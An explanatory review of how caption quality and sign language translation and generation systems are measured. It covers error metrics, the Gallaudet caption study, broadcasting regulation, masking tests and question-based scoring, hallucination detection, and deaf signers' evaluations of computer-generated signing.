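| Weights errors by severity | No | Yes, with a language model | Yes, by human judgement |
| Counts punctuation, speaker labels and sounds | No | No | Yes |
| What a tester needs | A correct transcript | A correct transcript, matched to the captions by hand, sentence by sentence | The same, plus the video and trained evaluators |

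None of the three metrics includes the caption delay. NER takes by far the most work, because people have to judge every error. In the Gallaudet study, two certified evaluators checked each other's work and agreed on every item. Language models may reduce this work, since an earlier experiment found substantial agreement between a fine-tuned model and human evaluators.

A 30-word passage from the study shows how the metrics differ. A presenter describes a family of raccoons falling through a porch ceiling and mentions "30 million views on TikTok". The automatic captions have "tick tock" for "TikTok" and join two sentences with a comma.

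- **Word error rate:** "Tick tock" is one substitution and one insertion, which gives 2/30, or 6.7%. The comma doesn't count.
- **ACE2:** The error falls on an important noun, and a ticking clock has little to do with a video app, so the penalty should be large. The exact figure depends on the language model, and nobody can work it out by hand.
- **NER:** Suppose the evaluators deduct 0.25 for a minor error and 1 for a major one (weights chosen for illustration). If they call both errors minor, the captions score 98.3 and pass. If they call "tick tock" major, the captions score 95.8 and fail.

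Either grade is defensible, because a hearing person who says the words aloud will recognise the app, but someone deaf from birth may not.

The metrics can also rank the captions for a whole clip in opposite orders. For one news clip, the broadcast captions had a word error rate of 27.9% but passed on NER with 98.1, while the automatic captions had a word error rate of 4.7% but failed on NER with 97.0. In 26 of the 70 clips, the automatic captions had the better word error rate and the broadcast captions had the better NER score.

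A tester who lacks the resources for NER can still measure punctuation separately. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) describe free software for this in *OpenWER*. They tried it on 1,000 English recordings transcribed by ten recognisers in December 2024. Microsoft and Whisper had almost the same word error rate, at 12.7% and 12.9%, but their punctuation error rates were 15.0% and 21.6%. Speechmatics had the fewest wrong words of the ten but worse punctuation than five of the others.

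### The Gallaudet study

Thompson and colleagues used 70 clips of live American television from news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. The clips ran from under 30 seconds to two minutes, and each was prepared in four versions. Two versions had the original broadcast captions, one with the original delay and one with the captions moved to match the speech. The other two had automatic captions from AppTek, which supplies American broadcasters, one in time with the speech and one about two seconds late. People probably produced most of the broadcast captions, but only the broadcasters know which ones.

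The 216 participants each watched 16 clips, four in each version, and 86 of them repeated this with new clips, giving 4,832 rated viewings in total. Because paid online surveys attract impostors, the researchers first met online recruits in a five-minute video call. Participants could change the size, colour and position of the captions, replay a clip and turn the sound on or off. They then rated caption quality and how much of the content they had understood on a scale from 1 to 7.

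| Captions | Average delay | Quality | Self-reported understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, in time with speech | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Automatic, in time with speech | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, delayed | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| Broadcast, delayed | About 8.5 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |

In the delayed versions, the automatic captions led by more than a point, but this lead is easy to misread because the broadcast captions were more than four times as late. Ratings of the broadcast captions fell 1.43 points with 8.5 seconds of delay, or about 0.17 points per second. Ratings of the automatic captions fell 0.39 points with two seconds of delay, or about 0.20 points per second. If each second of delay lowers ratings by the same amount, which the study didn't test, viewers disliked delay about equally in both kinds. An automatic service that took eight seconds to polish its text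 would then lose its advantage.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends an average delay of no more than 4.5 seconds for live subtitles. By the same rough arithmetic, cutting the American delay to that level would raise quality ratings by about two thirds of a point, a larger effect than that of any wording change the study tested.

Participants' comments support this finding. One would rather have "incomplete captions in sync" than better captions that lagged. Another found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large chunk was missing.

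Delay lowered hard of hearing participants' ratings of the broadcast captions by about two points and deaf participants' ratings by less. People who listen while they read have to reconcile the text with speech they partly hear, and late captions make that harder. The analysis by hearing status covered 126 deaf, 57 hard of hearing and 28 hearing people. Most people with hearing loss are hard of hearing, so the averages in the table probably understate how much delay would bother people with hearing loss overall.

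Age made less difference. When captions appeared without delay, participants under 35 liked automatic captions somewhat more than older participants did, but this difference shrank when the captions were delayed.

The sample was also well educated. More than three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, and 87% rated their own English as highly proficient. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who struggle to read English captions, for whom speed and wording may matter more.

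### Half the errors, almost the same rating

When captions appeared without delay, viewers rated the automatic ones only 0.1 points higher than the broadcast ones (plausible range 0 to 0.2), even though the automatic captions had half the word error rate.

| Metric | Broadcast average | Automatic average | Correlation with ratings, broadcast | Correlation with ratings, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
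| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The signs differ because a higher score is better for NER and worse for the other two metrics. Based on the squared correlations, word error rate accounts for 47% of the variation in clips' average ratings for broadcast captions but only 15% for automatic ones. ACE2, which was designed for automatic transcripts, did worst on automatic captions.

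Part of this gap may be a statistical effect. Word error rates varied less among the automatic captions, and less variation tends to weaken a correlation. A standard correction for this would raise the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.51 (ignoring the sign), still well short of 0.69. The correction wouldn't raise the correlation for NER, because NER scores varied more among the automatic captions. So the drop seems to be real, although each clip's average is based on only about 17 ratings.

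Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the three metrics is technology-neutral, meaning equally valid however a broadcaster makes its captions. Compared with viewers' ratings, word error rate and ACE2 overstate the quality of automatic captions, while NER slightly understates it.

Viewers saw hardly any difference between automatic and broadcast captions, but a regulator could easily favour one by mistake, depending on the metric it chose. If it required a word error rate of at most 20%, 51 of the 70 clips would pass with automatic captions and only 17 with broadcast captions, which would give broadcasters a strong reason to replace their captioners. If it required an NER score of 98 instead, four clips would pass with automatic captions and 11 with broadcast captions, which would favour the captioners.

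An automatic captioning vendor that cuts its word error rate from 20% to 15% improves its transcripts, but viewers may not rate its captions much higher. The study used only one vendor, so it can't show buyers how well any metric would rank two competing products.

The metrics were better at detecting severe failures. On financial programmes, the broadcast captions had a word error rate of 44.6%, against 9.8% for the automatic ones, and viewers also rated the broadcast captions much lower. Viewers gave sports captions low ratings too, but no metric showed a matching pattern.

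Viewers may also have given equal ratings because they missed some of the errors. Broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech. A deaf viewer with the sound off can see an error like "tick tock" but may never know that a sentence is missing. If so, deaf viewers would rate the broadcast captions too generously. Hard of hearing and hearing participants, who can hear some of what is missing, favoured the automatic captions more than deaf participants did, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't test it, though, and the result could have other causes.

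Self-reported understanding has the same weakness, because viewers can't report missing something they didn't know was said. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a quiz would measure something different, but argue that viewers' own experience should come first. That is reasonable for a talk show, but someone watching an evacuation order needs to know which road is closed. A tester could check this by asking a few factual questions after each clip, including some whose answers were in sentences the captions left out.

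### Verbatim or edited captions

Language models can now shorten captions as well as produce them, which may appeal to viewers who read slowly. Word error rate is a poor guide to whether they should shorten them. If an editor removed "you know" and "right?" from the raccoon passage, the three missing words would give an error rate of 10%, worse than the 6.7% for "tick tock". An NER evaluator would probably deduct nothing for these omissions.

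Most of the evidence suggests that viewers want verbatim captions. Some of the same Gallaudet researchers tested captions edited by a language model, because full captions might be too much for some viewers. They found that slowing the video down and keeping every word helped more. That isn't possible for a live broadcast, but Ofcom suggests that streaming services consider offering a choice of playback speeds.

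Thompson and colleagues also review a 2025 study in which DHH users preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one, though they appreciated human editing if it added little delay. In a 2026 study from the same review, showing fewer captions during fast-paced sports helped viewers follow the game, partly because the text covered less of the screen. A viewer might therefore want verbatim captions for an interview but fewer captions for a hockey match.

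US and UK rules both lean towards verbatim captions. In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allows paraphrasing only where time constraints make it necessary, and requires captions to keep slang and grammatical mistakes that are intentional. In the UK, Ofcom accepts some paraphrasing of very fast dialogue and the removal of "umms" that carry no meaning, but wants captions to keep a hesitation that says something about a character.

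AI editing makes it more important to let viewers choose between full and edited captions. A stenographer condenses a sentence because there is no time to type it all, but software can keep the full text and produce a shorter version from it, so viewers could switch between the two. If a broadcaster sends only the edited version, viewers can't recover what the software removed, and those who can't hear the programme can't judge whether the editing was fair.

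### Phone calls, meetings and clinics

Delays and missing speaker labels in captions do more harm in a conversation than on television, because the reader has to reply as well as follow. An eight-second delay is annoying during the news, but in a meeting the others will have changed the subject before the deaf participant can reply. Missing speaker labels, a common fault in the Gallaudet study's automatic captions, make it hard to know whom to answer when six people are talking.

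Accuracy figures from a vendor's tests may not hold in a meeting room. A 2024 comparison of 11 speech recognition services, cited by Thompson and colleagues, found that accuracy in controlled tests differed from accuracy in real use, especially in live streaming. Captions for phone calls may also include invented text, since every recogniser tested in Barański and colleagues' work on difficult business recordings produced it.

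Researchers are trying several ways to combine people and software in live captioning. One group has used language models to correct a stenographer's live captions. The 2025 project EvolveCaptions reduced the word error rate by adapting the recogniser to its users during a conversation. These approaches suit settings where someone present can hear the speech and has time to help, as is often the case in a lecture but seldom on a call to a bank.

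IP Relay lets a deaf or speech-impaired person make a phone call by typing, while an operator reads the text aloud and types the reply. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026) seeks comment on using speech recognition and synthetic voices for this service, and on whether the service needs quality metrics. The Gallaudet results are a reason not to rely on word error rate alone, because it is a weak guide to the quality of automatic television captions and may be no better for calls.

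Any average rating is too coarse for a clinic. If a doctor says "don't take this with aspirin" and the caption drops "don't", the patient may rate the captions highly and be harmed. A clinic should count errors in drug names, doses, dates and negations separately, as Hu and colleagues propose for medicine labels. It can also ask patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, which would reveal errors they couldn't detect.

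Marking doubtful words might help patients to know when to ask, but current software may not identify those words reliably. Kuhn and Zimmermann compared nine speech recognisers' confidence scores for each word with whether the word was correct. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for IBM to 0.52 for Whisper. With correlations this weak, many errors would go unmarked and many correct words would be marked as doubtful.

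### What regulators require

The US has detailed caption rules but no required score, and the FCC (2014) calls the standards it adopted "non-quantitative". Captions must be accurate, synchronous, complete and well placed. For live programmes, the FCC decides case by case whether errors kept viewers from following the programme and whether the broadcaster did what it could to limit delay.

The FCC's rules include an accuracy formula as a voluntary practice for companies that supply live captions. It subtracts the number of errors from the total number of words and divides the result by the total, so 70 errors in 7,000 words gives 99%. Each company sets its own minimum accuracy. The formula resembles one minus the word error rate, but it also counts punctuation errors that interfere with understanding.

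In July 2019, TDI, an American advocacy group for deaf and hard of hearing people, joined the National Association of the Deaf and others in petitioning the FCC to set metrics for live captions and issue guidance on automatic speech recognition. According to Next TV's *Broadcast, Cable Seek FCC Extension of Closed Captioning Comments*, they wanted the metrics to be "objective" and "technology-neutral". Seven years later, the FCC's rules still had no numerical threshold. The FCC's August 2026 order, *Closed Captioning of Video Programming*, reduces paperwork for people who make programmes for public-access channels but doesn't change their captioning duties.

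After a consultation in 2013, the UK regulator Ofcom required broadcasters to measure errors, speed and delay in their live subtitles every six months for two years. It published the results but set no binding score. Its April 2024 guidelines advise broadcasters to consider "quantitative models" of accuracy and delay but don't name one. Some respondents had asked for stricter wording, but Ofcom replied that the guidelines are recommendations, so the 4.5-second limit on delay is only a target.

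New British rules will extend to streaming and require the largest services to meet quotas for subtitles. Ofcom's *Draft plain English summary* of the planned code says these services must also report each year on subtitle quality, including accuracy and synchronisation. The consultation on the code closed on 7 August 2026. A separate Ofcom report from May 2026, *Television and on-demand programme services*, noted that streaming companies are increasingly exploring AI-assisted subtitles, and that these need careful assessment and continuing human oversight.

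Canada has gone further than either, with its broadcasting regulator introducing mandatory accuracy standards for live English-language captions in 2019. Thompson and colleagues list it among the regulators that have adopted NER. If the Gallaudet results hold there, a Canadian broadcaster that switches to automatic captions could score lower without its viewers noticing much difference. The study used American programmes and an American version of the scoring, so someone would need to repeat it in Canada to check this.

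### When a score displaces the viewers' needs

Thompson and colleagues are wary of writing any of these metrics into law. They warn of "value capture", in which people pursue a score for its own sake and neglect the needs it was supposed to represent. For example, a broadcaster could raise its NER score by paying for better punctuation and speaker labels, which the other two metrics ignore. But NER followed viewers' ratings no more closely than word error rate did, and the broadcaster might help viewers more by spending the same money on reducing delay.

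A single score also doesn't show how much viewers differ. Captions that one person finds excellent can be too fast, too small or in the wrong place for someone else. For many clips, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale. Nearly half the participants moved the captions to another part of the screen, and most changed the text size or the number of characters per line.

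The researchers suggest using metrics to check whether broadcasters supply a complete record of the words and sounds. The viewer's television or app would then adapt that record to the person watching. This would separate checking for missing information from deciding how to present it to each viewer. The plan is long-term because it would require new technical standards.

Without a metric, the American system depends heavily on complaints. A viewer has 60 days to complain and must give the FCC the channel, the date and time, and a detailed description of the problem. Viewers can report late or garbled text, but they can't report a missing sentence if they never knew that anyone had said it, so regulators need their own way to measure those errors.

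A limit on delay would be the easiest place to start, because delay is simple to measure and each extra second seems to lower viewers' ratings by about the same amount with either kind of captions. But captioners could meet the limit by leaving words out, so a regulator that sets one should also count the missing words.

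## Checking that a sign language translation comes from the signing

Speech recognisers sometimes produce sentences that nobody said, and so does software that translates sign language into text. The standard test for sign language translation often misses these errors because its sentences are easy to guess.

### From video to text

A translation system first turns the video into numbers that describe the signer's hands, face and body. A second component, usually a language model trained on a lot of ordinary text, then writes a sentence from those numbers, one word or part of a word at a time.

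Gloss-free systems learn only from videos paired with translated sentences. Gloss-supervised systems also learn from glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, such as SNOW or MOUNTAIN. In training, they must match stretches of video to these labels, which forces them to distinguish one sign from another. Someone who knows the sign language has to write glosses by hand, so most large collections have none, and developers increasingly train without them.

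Most published scores come from two collections. Phoenix-2014T has 8,257 clips of nine interpreters signing German television weather forecasts. CSL-Daily has 20,654 clips of ten people signing everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) used both to test six systems, five gloss-free and one gloss-supervised.

### What BLEU-4 rewards

The usual score, BLEU-4, measures how many of the word sequences in a system's output also appear in a reference translation. It takes the share of single words that match ($p_1$), then the shares of matching pairs, runs of three and runs of four, and combines them:

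$$\text{BLEU-4} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

*B* penalises output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output has at least as many words as the reference, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "tomorrow there will be snow in the mountains", and a system writes "rain" instead of "snow". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of its seven word pairs, three of its six three-word runs and one of its five four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2, so the score is 50. Another system correctly writes "the mountains will get snow tomorrow", but scores 0 because it matches only one pair and no longer run. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so a single sentence can't bring the score down to zero, but a system still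 scores higher for using familiar phrasing than for getting the weather right.

Weather forecasts reuse a lot of wording, and all but 59 of the 1,001 different words in the German test set also appear in the training data. Ranum and colleagues calculated that function words, such as "in" and "the", accounted for 37% of the six systems' BLEU-4 points. German prepositions occur 1,155 times in the test translations but only 57 times in the glosses, so a system has to supply most of them from its knowledge of German, which it can do without understanding the signing.

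### Hiding the hands and face

Ranum and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the signing by altering the videos and rerunning the six systems without retraining them. They covered the signer's hands, face or both in every frame, shuffled the frames, or replaced the visual information with random noise.

With both hands hidden, three of the systems kept 80% to 83% of their BLEU-4 score on the German forecasts. With the face hidden, every system kept 53% to 68% of its score. With hands and face hidden, the five gloss-free systems still scored about 7.3 points, nearly three times the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six systems on unaltered video. A new system that gains a point or two on this benchmark may therefore be better at writing German forecasts without being better at understanding signing.

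Ranum and colleagues describe the 7.3 points as what a system scores "while reading none of the signing", which goes too far. With noise in place of the video, every system scored 1.2 points or less, so the systems must have got something from the arms, the body or the outline of the covered hands. With plain boxes, which hide that outline, the systems lost about ten more percentage points, but the overall pattern was the same. A system that works with the hands hidden may also be using the face, where signers convey part of the meaning. However, the noise test may underestimate how much the systems guess, because they weren't trained on anything like noise.

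### Scoring a translation by asking questions about it

Language teachers often test comprehension by asking who did what, when and where. Ranum and colleagues adapted this into an automatic score, with one language model doing all the work:

1. The model lists the pieces of information in the reference translation, such as actions, quantities, times, places and negations. In the invented forecast, these are "tomorrow", "snow" and "in the mountains".
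2. It writes multiple-choice questions about each piece. "What will fall in the mountains?" might offer snow, rain, hail, ash and leaves, plus "not stated".
3. It discards any question that it can't answer from the reference, that it can answer without any text, or that has more than one right answer. "What makes mountains white in winter?" would fail because no one needs the forecast to answer it. On the German dataset, about 5,900 of 10,000 draft questions survived, roughly nine per sentence.
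4. It answers the remaining questions from the system's translation alone. The score is the percentage it gets right.

Suppose three questions remain for the invented forecast: what will fall, which area it covers and which day it is for. The translation with "rain" gets two right and scores 67%, while the correct paraphrase scores 100%. This reverses the BLEU-4 ranking, but 67% is still a high score for a translation that gets the weather wrong.

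The researchers validated the method on written text, for which human judgements already existed.

| Test | BLEU-4 | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under rewording, in two sets of translations | 2.1 and 3.1 | 12.5 and 23.0 |
| Correlation with human ratings of similarity in meaning | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Chance that a true paraphrase outscores a sentence with similar words but another meaning | 61% | 83% |

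The first row is the gap in score between paraphrases and unrelated sentences, divided by how much the score varies among paraphrases. A higher figure means rewording changes the score less.

The questions did better on every measure, but they share the weakness of the snow example. When the test's designers changed the meaning of English sentences by swapping a detail or two, the sentences still scored 55.7%, compared with 95.4% for true paraphrases, because most of the questions had the same answers as before. Such an average could hide a missing "not", so a clinic should require the right answer to each of the most important questions.

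One person also checked samples of the model's work and found 96% of 200 questions usable. Without the text, the checker answered correctly no more often than chance. The checker and the model agreed on 46 of 50 questions about real translations. On the other four, the checker chose "not stated" and the model picked an answer, so the automatic score is slightly too high.

However, no signer compared the translations with the videos. The German reference text comes from the spoken forecast, and an interpreter working quickly may leave out part of it. A system would then lose a point for not translating something the interpreter didn't sign.

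### How the ranking changes

The table gives both scores for the six systems, which Ranum and colleagues ran under the same conditions. Only SingleStream learned from glosses.

| System | BLEU-4, German | Questions, German | BLEU-4, Chinese | Questions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| FLA-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
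| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |

On the German forecasts, SingleStream is level with CiCo on BLEU-4 but scores 9.3 points higher on the questions. FLA-LLM moves from last place on BLEU-4 to third on the questions, but the five gloss-free systems are too close together to rank. On the Chinese dataset, the systems come in the same order on both measures, and SingleStream is well ahead on BLEU-4 too.

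C2RL's developers reported a BLEU-4 of 26.8 on the German dataset, which would put it second of the six systems, but it scored only 21.2 here. The score fell because every system was run with the same data preparation and scoring, not because of the new metric. Buyers should therefore be wary of comparing figures that different teams produced.

The researchers also repeated the masking test with the questions. The figures below are ranges across the six systems.

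| Damage to the video | Score kept, German | Score kept, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Hands hidden | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face hidden | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames shuffled | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Noise only | 8–15% | 1–6% |

The same designs that hardly needed to see the hands to translate German weather forecasts almost always failed without them on everyday Chinese sentences. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the German dataset, whose narrow subject makes guessing easy. A good score on it is poor evidence that a system can handle ordinary conversation.

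Thirty-one of the German test sentences appear word for word in the training data. BLEU-4 averaged 52.5 on these sentences and 21.4 on the rest. The question-based score was also higher on them, at 79.7% compared with 57.1%, so memorised sentences inflate it too, though less than they inflate BLEU-4. The repeated sentences are only about half as long as similar ones, which may also have made them easier.

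### Signers the system has never seen

A product has to work for signers who aren't in its training data, but the same interpreters appear in the training and test clips of Phoenix-2014T. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) trained three gloss-free systems nine times each, each time leaving one interpreter's clips out of the training data and testing on that interpreter.

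| System | BLEU-4, usual test | Average for unseen signers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCL | 22.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 and 5.4 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.4 | 10.5 | 3.6 and 17.3 |
| GASLT | 15.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 and 13.4 |

SignCL went from first place to last. When an interpreter who was not in its training data signed that the night would be mostly clear, it translated this as rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for the other two systems, 3.59 and 8.26, but each comes from a single interpreter, so the averages are a fairer summary.

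A shortage of training clips doesn't explain the drop. GFSLT-VLP got its worst result after training on 7,022 clips, almost as many as the 7,096 used for the usual test. But the researchers kept each system's original training settings, and tuning them for the new task might reverse part of the drop.

A fair test needs new sentences as well as new signers. In CSL-Daily, several people sign the same sentences, so a system tested on a new signer may already have learned the sentence from someone else. Artiaga and colleagues recommend test sets in which both the signers and the sentences are new, with results reported next to those from the usual test. A buyer could ask a vendor for both results.

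### Detecting invented translations

Test scores don't show a user whether the sentence on the screen is right. *Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) presents a warning signal that needs no reference translation. It compares each output word's probability given the real video with the higher of its probabilities given no video and given a video of something else.

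If a system gives "snow" a probability of 60% with the real video and 5% without it, the signing supports the word. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the system would have been almost as likely to write "snow" whatever the person signed. The full method also measures how much the video changes the system's internal calculations. It then averages the scores of the least supported tenth of the words, so a few guessed words can be enough to flag a whole sentence.

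The paper reports that the signal detected hallucinated translations with up to 97% accuracy. But the automatic check that supplied the labels seems to have counted nearly all of the Chinese translations as hallucinated, so a program that flagged every sentence would have done about as well. A more useful measure is how often the signal scores a hallucinated translation as riskier than a sound one, where chance is 50%.

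| System and dataset | Video comparison | System's own confidence | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss-supervised, German | 83% | 62% | 90% |
| Gloss-supervised, Chinese | 80% | 65% | 87% |
| Gloss-free, German | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Gloss-free, Chinese | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Comparing videos helped a great deal with the gloss-supervised system but added little for the gloss-free one, even though Hamidullah and colleagues argue that gloss-free systems need the comparison most.

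They have better evidence that gloss-free systems guess more. In one experiment, they forced both systems to begin a German sentence with "ab den" ("from the"). The gloss-free system continued with a fluent sentence about rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon, which the interpreter hadn't signed. The gloss-supervised system dropped the phrase mid-sentence and described a strong low over the North Sea bringing snow. Its output was ungrammatical but much closer to the reference translation.

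A developer could use such a signal to make an app ask the signer to repeat a sentence. Outside testers usually can't see a commercial product's word probabilities. As a cruder check, they could show the product people who are sitting still, scratching their heads or signing with their hands out of the frame, and count how often it writes a sentence anyway. They would also need to test it on real signing, just as speech recognisers tested on silent recordings also need to be tested on real speech.

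### Choosing among automatic metrics

Researchers also use scores other than BLEU-4. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) compared six metrics on four systems' translations of the German forecasts. BLEU, chrF and ROUGE count overlapping words or characters. BLEURT is a trained model that scores similarity in meaning, and GEMBA and G-Eval use a general language model to grade the translation.

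After a language model paraphrased the translations, the best system's BLEU score fell from 28.2 to 12.7, while its BLEURT score barely changed, from 0.597 to 0.604. The ranking of systems also depended on the metric, since SEM-SLT beat SpaMo on BLEU but lost to it on BLEURT.

The language models used as graders also tended to give the paraphrases higher scores, which is a bias because rewording can't make a translation more faithful to the signing. In one case, the reference translation forecast night frost in the south, but the system wrote that there would be severe frost in places. Paraphrasing the system's sentence raised its GEMBA score from 75 to 85 without correcting the error.

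All the metrics gave lower scores to translations with more invented content, but Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and the language-model graders are too lenient with fluent text. They recommend using these two kinds of metric alongside the older ones. That is sensible, but the study had no human ratings to show which metric was right, and none of the six uses the video. Question-based scoring doesn't use it either, but it lets a tester see which piece of information is missing.

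The same study used a language model to judge hallucinations. Out of 642 translations, the gloss-supervised system produced 24 that were entirely invented, and the three gloss-free systems produced between 59 and 177. Even the gloss-supervised system had at least a small hallucination in 54% of its translations.

### Sign-to-text on phones

All of these systems were trained on small datasets, and far more training data may reduce guessing. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) introduced SL2T, a gloss-free model trained on more than 100,000 hours of material in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in American Sign Language (ASL). The phone tracks points on the signer's body and sends only their positions to Google's servers, which return English text. The feature appeared on the Pixel 11 in August 2026 and reached some other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola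 phones on 1 December (Schenck, *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones*, 2026).

SL2T got a BLEURT score of 70 (here on a scale of 0 to 100) on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. Google DeepMind describes this as well above any earlier result. Most of the five sample translations in the announcement are close to the original. The worst left out the claws of a "bird of prey" and turned the bird into a creature that "eats grey", apparently because the model misread rapid fingerspelling.

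These results are a large advance on translating German weather forecasts, but they don't show how much the model guesses. BLEURT may score fluent but wrong translations too highly. A language model could also partly fill in some of the sample sentences from a few recognised signs, because they state general facts, such as that the US and Canada collect income tax at both federal and local level. Google DeepMind worked on preventing hallucination when nobody is signing, but its announcement gives no error rate for that and no results with parts of the signer hidden.

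Google's tool is meant only for low-stakes use, according to Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*. That is a much narrower purpose than the "on-demand ASL interpreter" that Schenck tells readers their phone is ready to be. The feature is a reasonable alternative to typing for signers who read English well, because they can check a message before sending it, but people who sign because they find English difficult can't check it this way.

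### General-purpose models

A deaf person might also try signing to an ordinary chatbot through a camera. In 2025, the leading multimodal models still had trouble with single signs. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 6,707 signs from China's national sign language dictionary. Each question showed one sign and offered four meanings, so random guessing would get 25% right.

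| | Written description of the sign | Picture | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 39% | 28% |

GPT-5 could usually work out a sign's meaning from a written description of the movements, so its main difficulty was recognizing them in video. The video figures come from clips sampled at ten frames per second. GPT-5 scored 53% at two frames per second, so the extra frames helped only a little.

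Even 57% overstates how well the model would do in use, because a real signer doesn't supply four options. *CNSL-bench* mostly used random wrong answers, and models did slightly worse when the wrong answers were closer in meaning to the right one. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026) instead asked models to name ASL signs in 668 short clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 24% correctly and GPT-5 named 16%, too few for either to follow a conversation. The comparison isn't fair, because Gemini received 64 frames per clip and GPT-5 received only eight.

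Neither benchmark covers the newer models that have replaced all of these. Zhao and colleagues have released their data and code, so a tester can put the same questions to a current assistant. A high score would show that it recognises dictionary signs made one at a time. To find out whether it understands signing, the tester would still need full sentences from unfamiliar signers, including some pairs that differ only in a headshake or raised eyebrows.

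## Testing computer-generated signing with deaf signers

When software turns English into signing, usually neither the hearing person who typed the sentence nor the deaf viewer can check the translation. Developers can ask deaf signers to judge the signing or, more cheaply, score the movements automatically, but the two methods often give different results.

### From a typed question to a signed one

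Zhang and colleagues, including researchers from Apple and Gallaudet University, built their signing generator in separate stages, which makes it easier to see where meaning gets lost. One of their examples is "Did the kids play at the park?"

1. GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, turns the sentence into glosses after reading almost 1,500 example translations. It writes KID, then PLAY with a mark for continuing action, then P-A-R-K spelled on the fingers, and ends with a sign that marks a question.
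2. GPT-4o also decides whether the English sentence is a yes/no question, a question with a word such as "who" or "where", a conditional or a negative. It labels this one a yes/no question.
3. A program looks up each gloss in a dictionary of 12,681 recordings and picks one recording for each sign.
4. The program joins the recordings into a moving skeleton and adjusts the eyebrows to suit the type of question.
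5. An image model turns each frame of the skeleton into a picture of a lifelike signer.

In the third step, the program often has several recordings of the same sign. It chooses the one that starts closest to where the previous sign ended, by minimising

$$d(i,j)=\sum_{p}\alpha_p\,\lVert x^{p}_{i,\text{last}}-x^{p}_{j,\text{first}}\rVert^2$$

Here *i* is the sign just finished, *j* is a candidate for the next one, and *x* gives the positions of the tracked points in the last frame of *i* and the first frame of *j*. The sum covers the body, face and hands (*p*), each with its own weight *α*. This rule makes the joins smoother but doesn't take meaning into account. For example, some recordings of BIG might mean "fairly big" and others "huge", and the program could pick the wrong one because its first hand position is closer to the end of the previous sign.

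If the signer's face didn't move, viewers could still partly recognize the park question, because its last sign also marks it as a question. The question about commuting by bicycle has no such sign, so it becomes a statement if the eyebrows don't move. Negation can also be lost. GPT-4o detected every negative sentence in the test, though it also labeled some others as negative, such as "Why do you hate video games?" But the system never adds a headshake, because it adjusts only the eyebrows, and only for questions. Viewers see the "not" only if GPT-4o includes a sign for it or the recordings happen to show it.

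*SignBot* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that signs but can't make facial expressions or lip movements. Its developers concede that this may affect understanding.

A dictionary of recorded signs also leaves out much of ordinary signing. In *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit*, Brown, Ranum and colleagues (2026) say that dictionary signs make up about 60% of spontaneous British Sign Language. The rest is mostly pointing, acting out what someone did, and signs improvised to show how an object looks or moves. Zhang and colleagues left out classifiers, the handshapes that stand for kinds of objects, because they had too few examples. Their system also translates each sentence separately, so it can't refer to a person by pointing to the place it gave them in an earlier sentence. Apple's page on Zhang and colleagues' study lists a follow-up from September 2026, DiscoSign, which considers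 the surrounding discourse when translating text into glosses.

### What 30 deaf and hard of hearing signers understood

All 30 participants used ASL as their main language, and 24 had learned it before the age of 10. In the main part of the study, each participant watched 21 short videos and typed an English translation of each. They then saw the intended sentence and rated the video's meaning, its ASL grammar and style, and its facial expressions. Three members of the research team graded the translations from 0 (little or no resemblance) to 4 (the same idea).

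| Video | Average grade for viewers' translations |
|---|---|
| Human signer | 3.89 |
| Full system without eyebrow changes | 3.55 |
| Full system | 3.42 |
| System given glosses written by people | 3.15 |

Viewers worked out most of what the system signed, but many disliked the way it signed. They rated the full system's meaning as at least acceptable in 53.8% of cases, its grammar and style in 65.3% and its facial expressions in 48.5%. (The paper's discussion puts poor ratings for grammar at close to 50%, so the first two figures may be the wrong way round.)

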